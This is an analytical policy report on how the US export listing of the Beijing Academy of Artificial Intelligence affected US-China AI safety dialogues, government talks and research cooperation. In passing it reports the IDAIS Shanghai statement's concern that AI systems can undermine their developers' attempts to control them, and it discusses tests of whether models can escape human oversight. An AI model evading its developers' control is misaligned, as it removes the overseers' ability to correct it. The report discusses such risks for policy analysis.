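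Famous safety researchers kept going to Shanghai. Hinton was there in July 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025). But the city was already competing with the academy for such speakers before the listing. Concordia AI (2024) held a forum on advanced AI safety at the Shanghai conference in July 2024, with Bengio among the experts. The academy might therefore have lost some of its role as a host even without any action by Washington.

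The listing most plausibly affected people whose decisions leave no public record, such as a postdoctoral researcher in California who receives an invitation from the academy, looks it up and declines. It cannot explain the drop in well-known Western participants between 2023 and 2024, or the NeurIPS rule, which came from confusion over the Treasury's lists and would have been just as mistaken if BAAI had never been listed.

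## What has happened to the safety dialogues?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have continued since the United States listed BAAI, but the academy seems to have dropped out. Its leaders signed the statements from the first three meetings, including the one it co-hosted in March 2024. None of them is listed as signing the July 2025 statement from Shanghai. Tsinghua University and several institutes in Shanghai now do much of what the academy used to do. The American and Chinese governments have also started talks on AI, but BAAI is not known to be involved.

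### The five meetings

An unofficial copy of the International Dialogues on AI Safety website lists the signatories of the first four statements. The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), an account from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). The account names the four founders of the series as participants, but its text does not list all the signatories.

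| Date | Place | Chinese partner | Signatories from BAAI | Signatories from Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | None named | Zhang Hongjiang | None |
| 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing | BAAI | Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan | Zhang Peng |
| 5–8 September 2024 | Venice | None named | Zhang Hongjiang, Wang Zhongyuan | Tang Jie |
| 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | None | None |
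| 17–19 April 2026 | London | None named | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, also lists Zhang Hongjiang as an author of the 2023 statement. It dates the 2023 meeting to 18–20 October, while the IDAIS website gives 31 October, which may be the day the organizers published the statement.

The scientists kept working on the ideas they had agreed on in Beijing. In Venice they called AI safety a "global public good". They asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and to fund research on how to check developers' and states' safety claims. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined them on the second day to discuss how to put this into practice.

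The Shanghai meeting focused on deception. The signatories pointed to growing evidence that some AI systems can already undermine their developers' attempts to control them, and are inclined to do so. They wanted developers to test models before release and monitor them afterwards. They also returned to the red lines of 2024, this time asking for limits that an international body could help verify. As in Beijing, they then presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives.

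The London meeting dealt mainly with the misuse of AI. Its participants predicted that individuals and groups with very limited resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, and that similar dangers in biology would follow soon after. They wanted governments and developers to agree on a legally binding threshold of cyberattack capability above which a model must pass tests before release. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordinating these efforts.

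Several of the London proposals concern models that anyone can download. A developer can't recall such a model after publishing it, so the signatories suggested delaying some releases and removing the most dangerous biological information from the training data. BAAI's researchers publish many such models and would have had practical experience to offer on both points.

### Did the listing keep BAAI away?

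The United States listed Zhipu in January 2025 and BAAI in March, and both were missing from the next statement. The timing suggests that the listing may explain BAAI's absence. The law did not require either institution to be absent, but the organizers might have left both out to avoid trouble with donors or American participants, or BAAI's leaders might have stayed away to spare their hosts embarrassment. Either would count as an effect of the listing. The organizers did not explain the absences in their account of the Shanghai meeting, and they do not publish their invitations.

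The choice of host is easy to explain without the listing. The Safe AI Forum, which organizes the series, has not used the same outside partner twice. It worked with the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, in Venice and with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in London. BAAI would probably not have hosted again so soon even if it had not been listed. The forum also became independent of FAR.AI in the second half of 2024, after the Beijing meeting, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

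Shanghai was also convenient. Its World AI Conference opened on 26 July, the day after the dialogue ended, so scientists could attend both on one trip. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the conference as a hub for workshops and policy dialogues because so many experts are in the city then.

The missing signatures are harder to explain, although the Chinese signatories had already changed a lot before the listings. Thirteen people working in mainland China signed the Beijing statement, and six of them do not appear on the Venice list half a year later, including Huang of BAAI, Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance. The organizers say another of the six, the Tsinghua professor Zhang Ya-Qin, took part in Venice, so his name may be missing by mistake.

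Eleven people working in mainland China signed in Venice, and six of them are missing from the Shanghai list, only slightly more turnover than before. If the six had dropped out at random, the chance that they would include all three signatories from BAAI and Zhipu would be about one in eight, which is unlikely but not extraordinary.

However, two of the other three had also worked with the academy. Zeng Yi once headed its ethics center, and Yang Yaodong of Peking University has led safety research there. Five of the six who dropped out therefore had a past or present role at BAAI or Zhipu, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The listing cannot explain the absence of the sixth, Yang Chao of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the hosts.

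This pattern is consistent with the organizers avoiding people close to the academy, but also with the fact that hosts tend to bring their own people. BAAI had three signatories when it hosted, more than at any other meeting. In Shanghai, eight people working in mainland China signed for the first time, five of them from universities, institutes or companies in that city. Seats were limited, so the organizers had to leave out some earlier participants, and colleagues may well have come or stayed away together. Chinese limits on foreign travel cannot explain the absences, because the meeting was in China.

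Some of the people involved were willing to associate publicly with the listed institutions. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of the dialogues, gave a keynote speech for BAAI's conference in June 2025, about six weeks before the Shanghai meeting. Later that year, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, and the head of FAR.AI, Adam Gleave, were both initial signatories of an international appeal for binding limits on AI, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*. Gleave had signed all of the first four IDAIS statements. Tang signed under Zhipu's current name, Z.ai.

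An open appeal is easier to join than a closed meeting, so Tang's signature does not show that the organizers would have invited him to Shanghai. The signatories of both documents also signed as individuals and listed their employers mainly to identify themselves. Still, if the listing had made Western researchers unwilling to put their names beside Zhipu's, that would have been visible in the appeal.

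The listing probably had little to do with the choice of Shanghai, but it may well have had something to do with the absence of signatories from the academy. Zhang Hongjiang's absence is the most suggestive, because he had signed every statement until then and held views on extreme risk close to those of the Western participants. If he or one of his colleagues signed in London, seats and local hosts probably explain the gap in Shanghai. If nobody from the academy signed in London either, a lasting decision becomes more likely, though two meetings would still be a small sample.

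### Singapore and China's safety network

The dialogues are one of several channels between Chinese and foreign safety researchers, and at least one other remained open to BAAI after the listing. In April 2025, a month after the listing, Singapore gathered researchers from many countries to agree on what safety research the world needs most, and a BAAI researcher contributed.

The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems once they are in use. Its topics include how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI. Of the eight experts who planned it, two (Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin) were from Tsinghua and none was from BAAI. The organizers had presumably chosen them before the listing, so BAAI's absence reflects Tsinghua's standing more than American export controls. Six of the eight had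 also signed at least one IDAIS statement, a sign of how small this community is.

Singapore held a second exchange in May 2026, which produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It was meant to encourage governments and companies to spend more on safety research, when revenue from the most advanced models had grown by more than 400 percent in a year. It is unclear whether anyone from BAAI took part again, which would be worth knowing because the organizers planned this meeting entirely after the listing.

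Tsinghua also has a place in the International AI Safety Report, a Bengio-led review of the scientific evidence. The 2026 edition names Zhang Ya-Qin, but the report drew on senior Tsinghua scientists before BAAI was listed, so his role does not show that anyone replaced the academy.

BAAI's most formal tie to foreign safety institutes is through the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), of which it was an early member. CnAISDA is a network of several existing Chinese institutes, whereas countries such as Britain have a single government safety institute. The United States has not listed the network itself.

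A foreign safety institute can therefore meet the whole network, including BAAI, and publish joint work with it. Sharing private material is harder. Suppose an American institute wants Chinese experts to try out a new test for dangerous behavior but keep it secret so that developers can't train their models to pass it. If the institute emails the code to every member, it exports the code to BAAI and generally needs a license. It can send the code to an unlisted member instead, but that member would need a license to pass it on to BAAI.

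The simplest solution for the foreign institute is to leave BAAI out of its correspondence. The academy could then lose much of the benefit of belonging to the network without being expelled. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and the network's known work so far has mostly been representing China in discussions, which the listing doesn't restrict.

### Who hosts the exchange now

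The Chinese government has done more than the American one to make Shanghai a meeting place. Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in July 2025, as Concordia AI reported, and Xi Jinping gave the keynote a year later. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by specialists, describes that conference as a crucial place for China to promote its own model of AI development. At the same time, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended.

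BAAI's conference in Beijing could hardly have competed with this, even if the US had not listed the academy. BAAI depends on the support of a city government, while Shanghai had the premier and then the president. A foreign scientist who wants Chinese leaders to hear a warning about AI now has good reason to go to Shanghai.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the closest substitute for BAAI. It also builds large models, and its director, Zhou Bowen, took part in the 2025 dialogue. Two of its researchers signed the statement. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the other host, is smaller and more academic, but its head, Andrew Yao, has been central to the dialogues since they began.

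Many of the people in the dialogues come from Tsinghua. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two of the four founders, both hold posts there. In March 2026 Fynn Heide, the head of the Safe AI Forum, led a delegation to the university's College of AI for a seminar on safety, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The university also has access to people outside computer science. A governance forum at the 2025 Shanghai conference brought together a former Chinese vice minister of science and the head of the United Nations University, according to the website of Tsinghua's institute for AI governance.

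The Institute of AI Safety and Governance in Beijing could also take over some of the academy's role. Its head, Zeng Yi, has worked with Western researchers on AI ethics since his time at BAAI. But the institute specializes in safety and governance and lacks the academy's long experience of building large models. Zeng's absence from the Shanghai statement also shows that his institute did not simply replace BAAI at the dialogues.

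After losing BAAI, the dialogues kept their access to officials and may even have gained some. Two signatories in Shanghai came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body that helps write technical standards. No one from the academy had signed before. The dialogues also kept a link to companies that build models, since a co-founder of the Shanghai developer Stepfun signed.

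The dialogues lost some continuity. Only three people working in mainland China appear on all of the first three lists: Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Zeng. Yao was the only one of them who signed in Shanghai. Personal trust matters in meetings where scientists from rival countries discuss how their own systems might fail, and newcomers need time to build it. Zhang was also unusual in having both run a company and warned publicly about extreme risk.

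The exchange has moved away from BAAI but still involves institutions with military ties. McFaul and colleagues found that Tsinghua has won AI-related contracts from the Chinese military, whereas there is no public record of BAAI winning one. A Western participant who avoids BAAI because of the Pentagon's worries and then works with a Tsinghua laboratory may have gained little beyond a partner that is not on the list.

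### Talks between the two governments

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first talks devoted to AI. They did not announce a second round. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the two governments then had no regular channel on AI for more than a year. This gap began before BAAI was listed, so the listing cannot have caused it.

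Talks on AI safety came up again when President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, but accounts of the outcome differ. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two sides agreed to launch new talks. Lim and Kok (2026) wrote in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides discussed the idea without formalizing it. The former American officials in Chow's article supported talks because Washington would learn more about China's progress and weaknesses in AI, a reason that does not require much trust.

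Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue was now in place and the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Officials therefore discuss AI safety in the same talks as tariffs, where China could also ask the United States to delist its institutes.

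Trump and Xi approved the alert channel at a summit in Washington later that month (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The name reflects the Trump administration's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence".

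The governments made this progress during a much larger dispute than the one over BAAI. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models by training on their output. China called the accusation "groundless", and the talks went ahead twelve days later. Since that dispute did not stop the talks, the listing of one research institute was never likely to.

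Before another Trump-Xi meeting in November, Bessent said the dialogue in Shenzhen would cover methods for testing models as well as the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

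Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to involve humans in every military decision that uses AI, which goes well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). It is unclear whether officials also held the separate session on AI that the White House had promised. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that export controls remained in dispute. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

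Experts disagree about how useful the alert channel will be. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that it could work without deep trust because the two countries share weaknesses. He thought named contacts and an agreed way to classify incidents would help officials find out what had happened before they misjudged each other. The history of such channels gives some reason for doubt. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, questioned whether the governments would use the new channel effectively.

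Lim and Kok also noted that the plan leaves out private companies, even though these companies build most of the systems that could cause an incident. Their absence could give research institutes a role. Finance and trade officials will need technical experts to compare methods for testing AI models, and BAAI has run a large testing platform for years. But American experts who want to share unpublished test code will find it easier to work with a Chinese institute that is not on the Entity List.

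## Was the listing worth its cost to safety cooperation?

Nobody outside the US government can say with confidence whether listing BAAI was worth it, because the benefit depends on military work that the government has alleged but not documented. The harm to safety cooperation is easier to judge and seems modest. Most of it probably comes from people avoiding the academy and from funding rules that later drew on the Entity List, because the export ban itself forbids little of what the safety dialogues did.

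### The case for the listing

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the March 2025 additions as a way to keep American goods away from foreign militaries. In the bureau's press release, Lutnick promised not to let adversaries "exploit American technology to bolster their own militaries", and Kessler said that American technology "should never be used against the American people". They were defending all 80 additions, and neither mentioned BAAI or its part in safety dialogues.

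Supporters of the listing reason that the academy's safety work is irrelevant. If an institute develops chips for the military, selling it servers helps the military, whatever safety statements its chairman has signed. An exemption for hosts of safety meetings would also be easy to abuse, since any Chinese laboratory with military customers could protect itself by organizing a conference. This is a good argument against an automatic exemption, but critics of the listing don't need one. They can ask officials to count the lost cooperation as a harm and to demand stronger evidence before accepting it.

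*US closes some tech export control*, a commentary in the China newsletter Sinocism, welcomed the March additions for closing known loopholes. The United States had listed the server maker Inspur in 2023 but left its subsidiaries free to buy American chips. This is a strong reason to list the subsidiaries, but it does not apply to BAAI, which nobody has accused of buying chips for a listed parent company.

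Other supporters of export controls distrust the dialogues. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing treats AI talks as a chance to get technology it needs to catch up. It recommends that the two governments discuss only safety, while Washington tightens export controls in a "maximum pressure" campaign. The article accepts that the countries will eventually have to cooperate, for example to stop terrorists from using AI to make a biological weapon. The article discusses official talks, but a supporter of the listing could apply the same policy to BAAI by continuing to meet its scientists while refusing to sell it equipment.

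It is uncertain how much the refusal achieves, since the listing mainly deprived BAAI of ordinary electronics and software. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of observations from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that even the national controls on advanced chips have had mixed results. Chinese engineers described Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and the most advanced Chinese models still depended largely on Nvidia chips that developers accessed through partners abroad. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society concluded that the controls impose measurable costs, but that Chinese developers have adapted and further tightening would achieve less.

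Chinese developers spend a lot of engineering time adapting their models to domestic chips. FlagGems, BAAI's project for running models on different makes of chip, might reduce that work and so weaken the American controls. BAAI could therefore matter more than its size suggests. This is a plausible strategic reason to worry about BAAI, although BIS did not give it. The listing would be a poor remedy, however, because BAAI can keep publishing the software.

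### The case against

The Wire China predicted in April 2025, a month after the decision, that the blacklisting was "set to make it harder for countries to work together" against AI's risks. This has held up fairly well for BAAI, which no longer appears in the dialogues' known statements and whose American partners now face stricter funding rules. The prediction has been less accurate for cooperation in general. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes exchanges among think tanks, experts and companies as relatively active even while the official talks were stalled.

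In a statement reported by Chen, BAAI complained more broadly that the decision had "seriously undermined open cooperation in global AI". Other Chinese laboratories might conclude from BAAI's treatment that the US government gives no credit for openness and that meeting foreigners only attracts attention.

A supporter of the listing can reply that an institute that publishes its models can still do private work for an army, so its openness should not count in its favor. There is also no clear sign that the listing discouraged Chinese leaders from talking about safety. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research group that warns of human extinction from AI, quotes Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control" and notes that Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined US Senator Bernie Sanders for a public discussion of AI risk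 in April 2026. But the memo collects encouraging statements, so it would not show whether a laboratory had quietly stopped accepting foreign invitations.

The loss of a familiar organizer could matter more later, if the two countries try to share complicated safety technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarizes work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorized nuclear detonation, which were then simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. RAND's *How Might the United States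 Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from that case that past contact between specialists can be critical to later cooperation.

BAAI's leaders had built trust with Western scientists over three dialogues. Trust is largely between individuals, though, and the listing does not stop a Western scientist from calling Zhang Hongjiang. The harm to safety cooperation depends on how many of these contacts have survived.

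### Does the harm come from the ban or from avoidance?

A repeat of the March 2024 meeting would still be lawful. The ban harms a narrower kind of work, in which Western researchers would give BAAI equipment or private code. There is little public evidence that BAAI and Western safety researchers were doing much of this before the listing.

Avoidance can affect almost everything else. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security center at Tsinghua, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet directly. She wants them to be able to compare methods without fearing political, regulatory or reputational consequences, such as trouble with future travel. She does not discuss BAAI, and the fears she describes have many causes besides the Entity List. She also asks both governments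 to avoid new sanctions immediately before a dialogue. The BAAI listing did not conflict with that request, since the two governments had no AI talks scheduled in March 2025.

An Entity List entry does not always keep an organization out of safety work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. One of them worked for Huawei, which is also on the Entity List, and others worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The document lists nobody under BAAI's name. Since employees of American companies contributed alongside one from Huawei, the Entity List alone is a poor explanation for BAAI's absence. The organizers may have preferred other Chinese institutes, or BAAI may have declined. The list may also leave out some people who attended.

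Supporters of the listing can fairly say that BIS is not responsible for every lawful seminar that a nervous administrator cancels. This defense has weakened since 2026, when the Pentagon began using the Entity List to decide which research to fund. An American scientist who avoids BAAI to protect a Pentagon grant is reading the rules correctly. One can still support the listing and oppose the funding rules, because different officials adopted those rules a year later for their own reasons.

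Critics can fairly say that American officials had reason to expect institutions to overreact to the list, since the IEEE had unnecessarily banned Huawei reviewers in 2019. Officials could have published guidance on BAAI's conferences and safety meetings on the day of the decision. This would have taken the government little effort and would not have given the academy any chips.

### Is BAAI replaceable?

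BAAI was fairly easy to replace as a host. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the October 2024 survey, named five Chinese institutions as the most promising partners for foreign safety institutes. It recommended three of them for international cooperation: BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. The Shanghai laboratory and Tsinghua were already active before the listing, and the dialogues have since relied on them more.

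The technical side of Chinese safety work has also grown without BAAI at its center. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, describes a network in which Shanghai builds many of the tools for testing models while institutes in Beijing work on which risks to test for and why. The Shanghai laboratory's testing platform, OpenCompass, covers hundreds of benchmarks. Triolo argues that an institution that trains large models learns things about testing them that outsiders cannot easily learn, such as how safety training changes a model's other abilities. BAAI also has this kind of experience, but Triolo does not mention the academy when describing the network. He was reporting from a conference in Shanghai, which may have made the local laboratory look more important than it would from Beijing.

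BAAI's leaders may be harder to replace than its role as a host for meetings. Graylin found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of obeying government rules, and that the risk of losing control of AI remains "largely absent from lab priorities". Zhang Hongjiang and Huang Tiejun were exceptions because they took this risk seriously while helping to lead an institute that built large models. If such people are rare, losing touch with two of them matters even though other institutions can host meetings. Triolo is more optimistic than Graylin and believes Chinese thinking on safety has changed a great deal since 2025, so Zhang's and Huang's views may become less unusual.

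The argument that the dialogues can move to another host also gets weaker each time the United States uses it. They could move from BAAI to the Shanghai AI Laboratory because the laboratory had the staff, the models and the official support. If Washington listed the laboratory as well, the organizers would have to turn to a host that had fewer of these advantages.

### Does safety research pass on capabilities?

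Some safety research also makes AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people prefer. This makes the model less likely to give harmful advice, but also a much better assistant for any purpose, including military planning. Research into how models work internally, which some scientists pursued for safety, also seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts (Guest and Williams 2024, *Topics for track IIs*).

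Guest and Williams judged topics for unofficial US-China meetings by two risks. A discussion might spread knowledge of how to build AI with offensive or "dual-use" abilities (those with both harmful and beneficial uses). It might also reveal how advanced a country's AI is when its government wants to keep that secret. They rated agreement on red lines and methods for detecting abnormal system behavior as low-risk topics. They worried more about tests of offensive abilities, such as helping to design a biological weapon. Testers often use special prompts or extra training to bring out a model's full ability, and a rival could use the same methods to make a more dangerous model. Guest and Williams were less concerned about sharing tests of whether a model can escape human oversight, because a rival would find that ability hard to use as a weapon.

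*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, considers four risks of cooperation. Joint work could advance AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They judged shared protocols and research on verification (ways to check claims about an AI system) to be easier areas for cooperation than shared infrastructure and model testing. A method for confirming how much computing power a developer used, for instance, probably would not help anyone build a better model, whereas a joint test of a model's hacking abilities might reveal sensitive information. But they did not recommend avoiding the harder areas altogether, and noted that a test for false or biased answers would expose few secrets.

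Other researchers have sorted topics by how likely the two countries are to agree. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes a poll of people with experience of US-China dialogues, who rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. These methods help in choosing an agenda, but sharing work on a topic can still be risky even if both countries agree on it.

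| Analysis | Criteria | Example from the easier end | Example from the harder end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest and Williams | Spread of dangerous abilities; disclosure of how advanced a country's AI is | Red lines | Tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons |
| Bucknall and colleagues | Advancing AI everywhere; helping the rival more; exposing secrets; chances to do harm | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Tests of hacking ability |
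| Siddiqui and colleagues | Overlap between American and Chinese documents | Transparency for users | Privacy |

Both analyses of leakage are based on reasoning about what each topic involves, not on measurements of actual leaks. Some of the researchers also have a stake in the answer. Saad Siddiqui worked at the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, and Yoshua Bengio, a founder of the dialogues, was another of Bucknall's co-authors. But more cautious analysts reach similar conclusions. RAND considers it safer to discuss risk-management protocols or incident reporting than to cooperate on technical work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends limited sharing of information about emerging threats and ways to detect dangerous abilities, with less sensitive subjects left to unofficial dialogues.

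By these standards, BAAI's best-known safety work was low in risk. The Beijing meeting mainly produced a public list of red lines, which Guest and Williams cite as a suitable subject. A shared testing project built on FlagEval would have needed more care, depending on what it tested.

The Entity List instead limits cooperation based on who the partner is. It restricts giving BAAI private code for detecting abnormal behavior just as much as private code for testing hacking skills. Bucknall and colleagues noticed a similar gap in government guidance for researchers, which often covers checking a partner's identity but includes little about the particular technology. Avoidance makes the mismatch worse because a nervous institution can cancel public talks and joint statements, which carry the least risk of a leak, as easily as a technical project.

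Supporters of the listing can reply that people at meetings do not always stick to the agenda. Even the news that a company has started testing for a certain danger can hint at what its models can do. Guest and Williams also left spying out of their analysis. These are reasonable worries about any meeting with Chinese scientists, including those at Tsinghua and in Shanghai. They justify special treatment for BAAI only if the academy is more likely to pass on what it learns to the military, and that question depends on the unpublished evidence.

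### Do chip limits leave less for safety testing?

Several people at Chinese AI companies told Graylin that American chip controls harm safety. Testing a model requires some of the same computers as training it, so a developer with too few chips may test less thoroughly. They argued that the United States would let Chinese developers have more computing power if it really cared about safety.

A shortage of computing power could plausibly reduce safety work. The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends that developers of open models try to retrain them for harmful purposes before release, to find out what a criminal could do with them. This takes computing power that a developer could otherwise use to improve its product. Bucknall and colleagues also note that some advanced safety research needs a lot of computing power because the models are so large.

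But the people making this claim also want more chips for commercial reasons, and Graylin's own findings are a reason to doubt it. Developers who treat safety as a legal obligation will probably do the required tests and use any extra chips to train better models. More computing power could then increase the danger, because models would become more capable without being tested more. The claim would be more convincing if Chinese developers published how much of their computing goes to safety and how that share changed after the controls tightened.

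The argument is even weaker when applied to BAAI. The national chip controls began more than two years before the listing, so the listing added only a little to the academy's shortage of computers. FlagEval also lacked tests for escape from human control before the listing, probably more because of priorities than because of that shortage.

### Disagreements about facts and values

More information could settle several of these disputes. The government knows what evidence it had of military work, and the dialogues' organizers know whether they stopped inviting BAAI. A survey of Western researchers could show how many turned down the academy after March 2025 and why. It is harder to find out whether the dialogues reduce the chance of a disaster, since the kinds of disaster their supporters hope to prevent have never happened.

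People also disagree about what the dialogues are for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants official talks to produce agreements that limit China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this treats the talks like arms treaty negotiations. People who see the scientists' meetings as part of such a negotiation will regard BAAI as a representative of the other side, while those who see them as a way for engineers to learn from each other's mistakes will regard it as a colleague.

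The journalist Sebastian Mallaby calls the chip controls "an act of aggression" and thinks Washington should consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. The article from the Council on Foreign Relations calls for tighter controls alongside the talks. The two positions differ partly over a fact, how much the controls slow China down, and partly over how much an American lead is worth compared with a better chance that both countries build AI safely.

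People can agree on the likely facts about BAAI and still disagree about listing it. Suppose two officials agree that there is a 30 percent chance that the academy has designed chips for the Chinese military, and that listing it will end one useful channel between scientists. One may support the listing because she thinks the United States should not take that chance with a rival's army. The other may oppose it because he wants a higher probability before penalizing a research institute whose leaders share his fears about AI.

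## Could the listing be lifted or narrowed?

As of December 2026, BAAI appears to still be on the Entity List, on the terms BIS set in March 2025. Removing it would normally require every department on the committee that listed it to agree, and three US-China summits in 2026 have brought no sign of such agreement. BIS could more easily take smaller steps, such as publishing guidance on meetings with the academy.

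### The academy's status and its public demand

There is no public record of any change to the academy's entry, so the presumption of denial and footnote 4 still apply. The government did not update the Entity List between October 2025 and mid-June 2026, according to *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report.

Within days of the listing, BAAI publicly asked to be removed. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* quotes the academy's argument that AI is a shared resource for humanity, "akin to electricity". There is no sign that the academy followed this with a formal request, but it may have filed one privately, since BIS does not normally publish them.

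### How removal works

A listed organization may ask the End-User Review Committee to remove or modify its entry by writing to the committee's chair with its reasons. BIS estimates that such a filing takes 15 hours. That may be enough to complete the paperwork, but lawyers would need much longer to prepare a serious answer to an accusation of military work.

Officials from Commerce, the Pentagon and the other departments on the committee then vote. As the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in the rule that listed BAAI, a majority can add an entry, but removing or modifying one requires a unanimous vote. A single department can therefore keep the academy on the list even if all the others want to remove it. Removing only footnote 4 from the academy's entry would also require a unanimous vote.

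If one department vetoes a removal, a department that disagrees can appeal to more senior officials from the same departments, who decide by majority. The dispute can go as high as the President. The Pentagon could therefore delay a removal that the White House wanted, but probably could not prevent it.

The academy's public arguments would not make a strong case for lifting or narrowing the listing, because they rest on its openness and do not address the accusation in detail. The academy would have a better case if it named the customers for any chips it had designed and invited American officials to visit.

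Suing would be difficult too, because the law behind the Entity List exempts BIS from the ordinary rules under which American courts overturn arbitrary decisions. BAAI would have to argue that BIS had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, which is much harder than pointing to an error. Listings can rest on simple errors, as a recent case over the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies showed. WuXi AppTec, a Chinese drug-services company, got off that list through a court order. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026), the judge found that officials had confused the share of a fund's money invested in WuXi with the share of WuXi the fund owned.

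### Two Chinese organizations that came off the list

The closest precedent is the Institute of Forensic Science, a laboratory of China's Ministry of Public Security. BIS listed it in May 2020 over the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. China complained that the listing hindered cooperation against illegal drugs. The United States removed the institute from the list in November 2023, the day after Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco. In return, China agreed to act against companies that supply the chemicals for making fentanyl.

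The institute came off the list without having to disprove the accusation, because Washington wanted something from the Chinese government and Beijing had made the removal one of its conditions. Talks on AI safety could in principle lead to BAAI's removal in the same way, if the new government dialogue on AI needed the academy's experience in testing models. But the academy is in a weaker bargaining position, because China can send experts from the Shanghai AI Laboratory or Tsinghua to the same talks and so has less reason to insist on BAAI.

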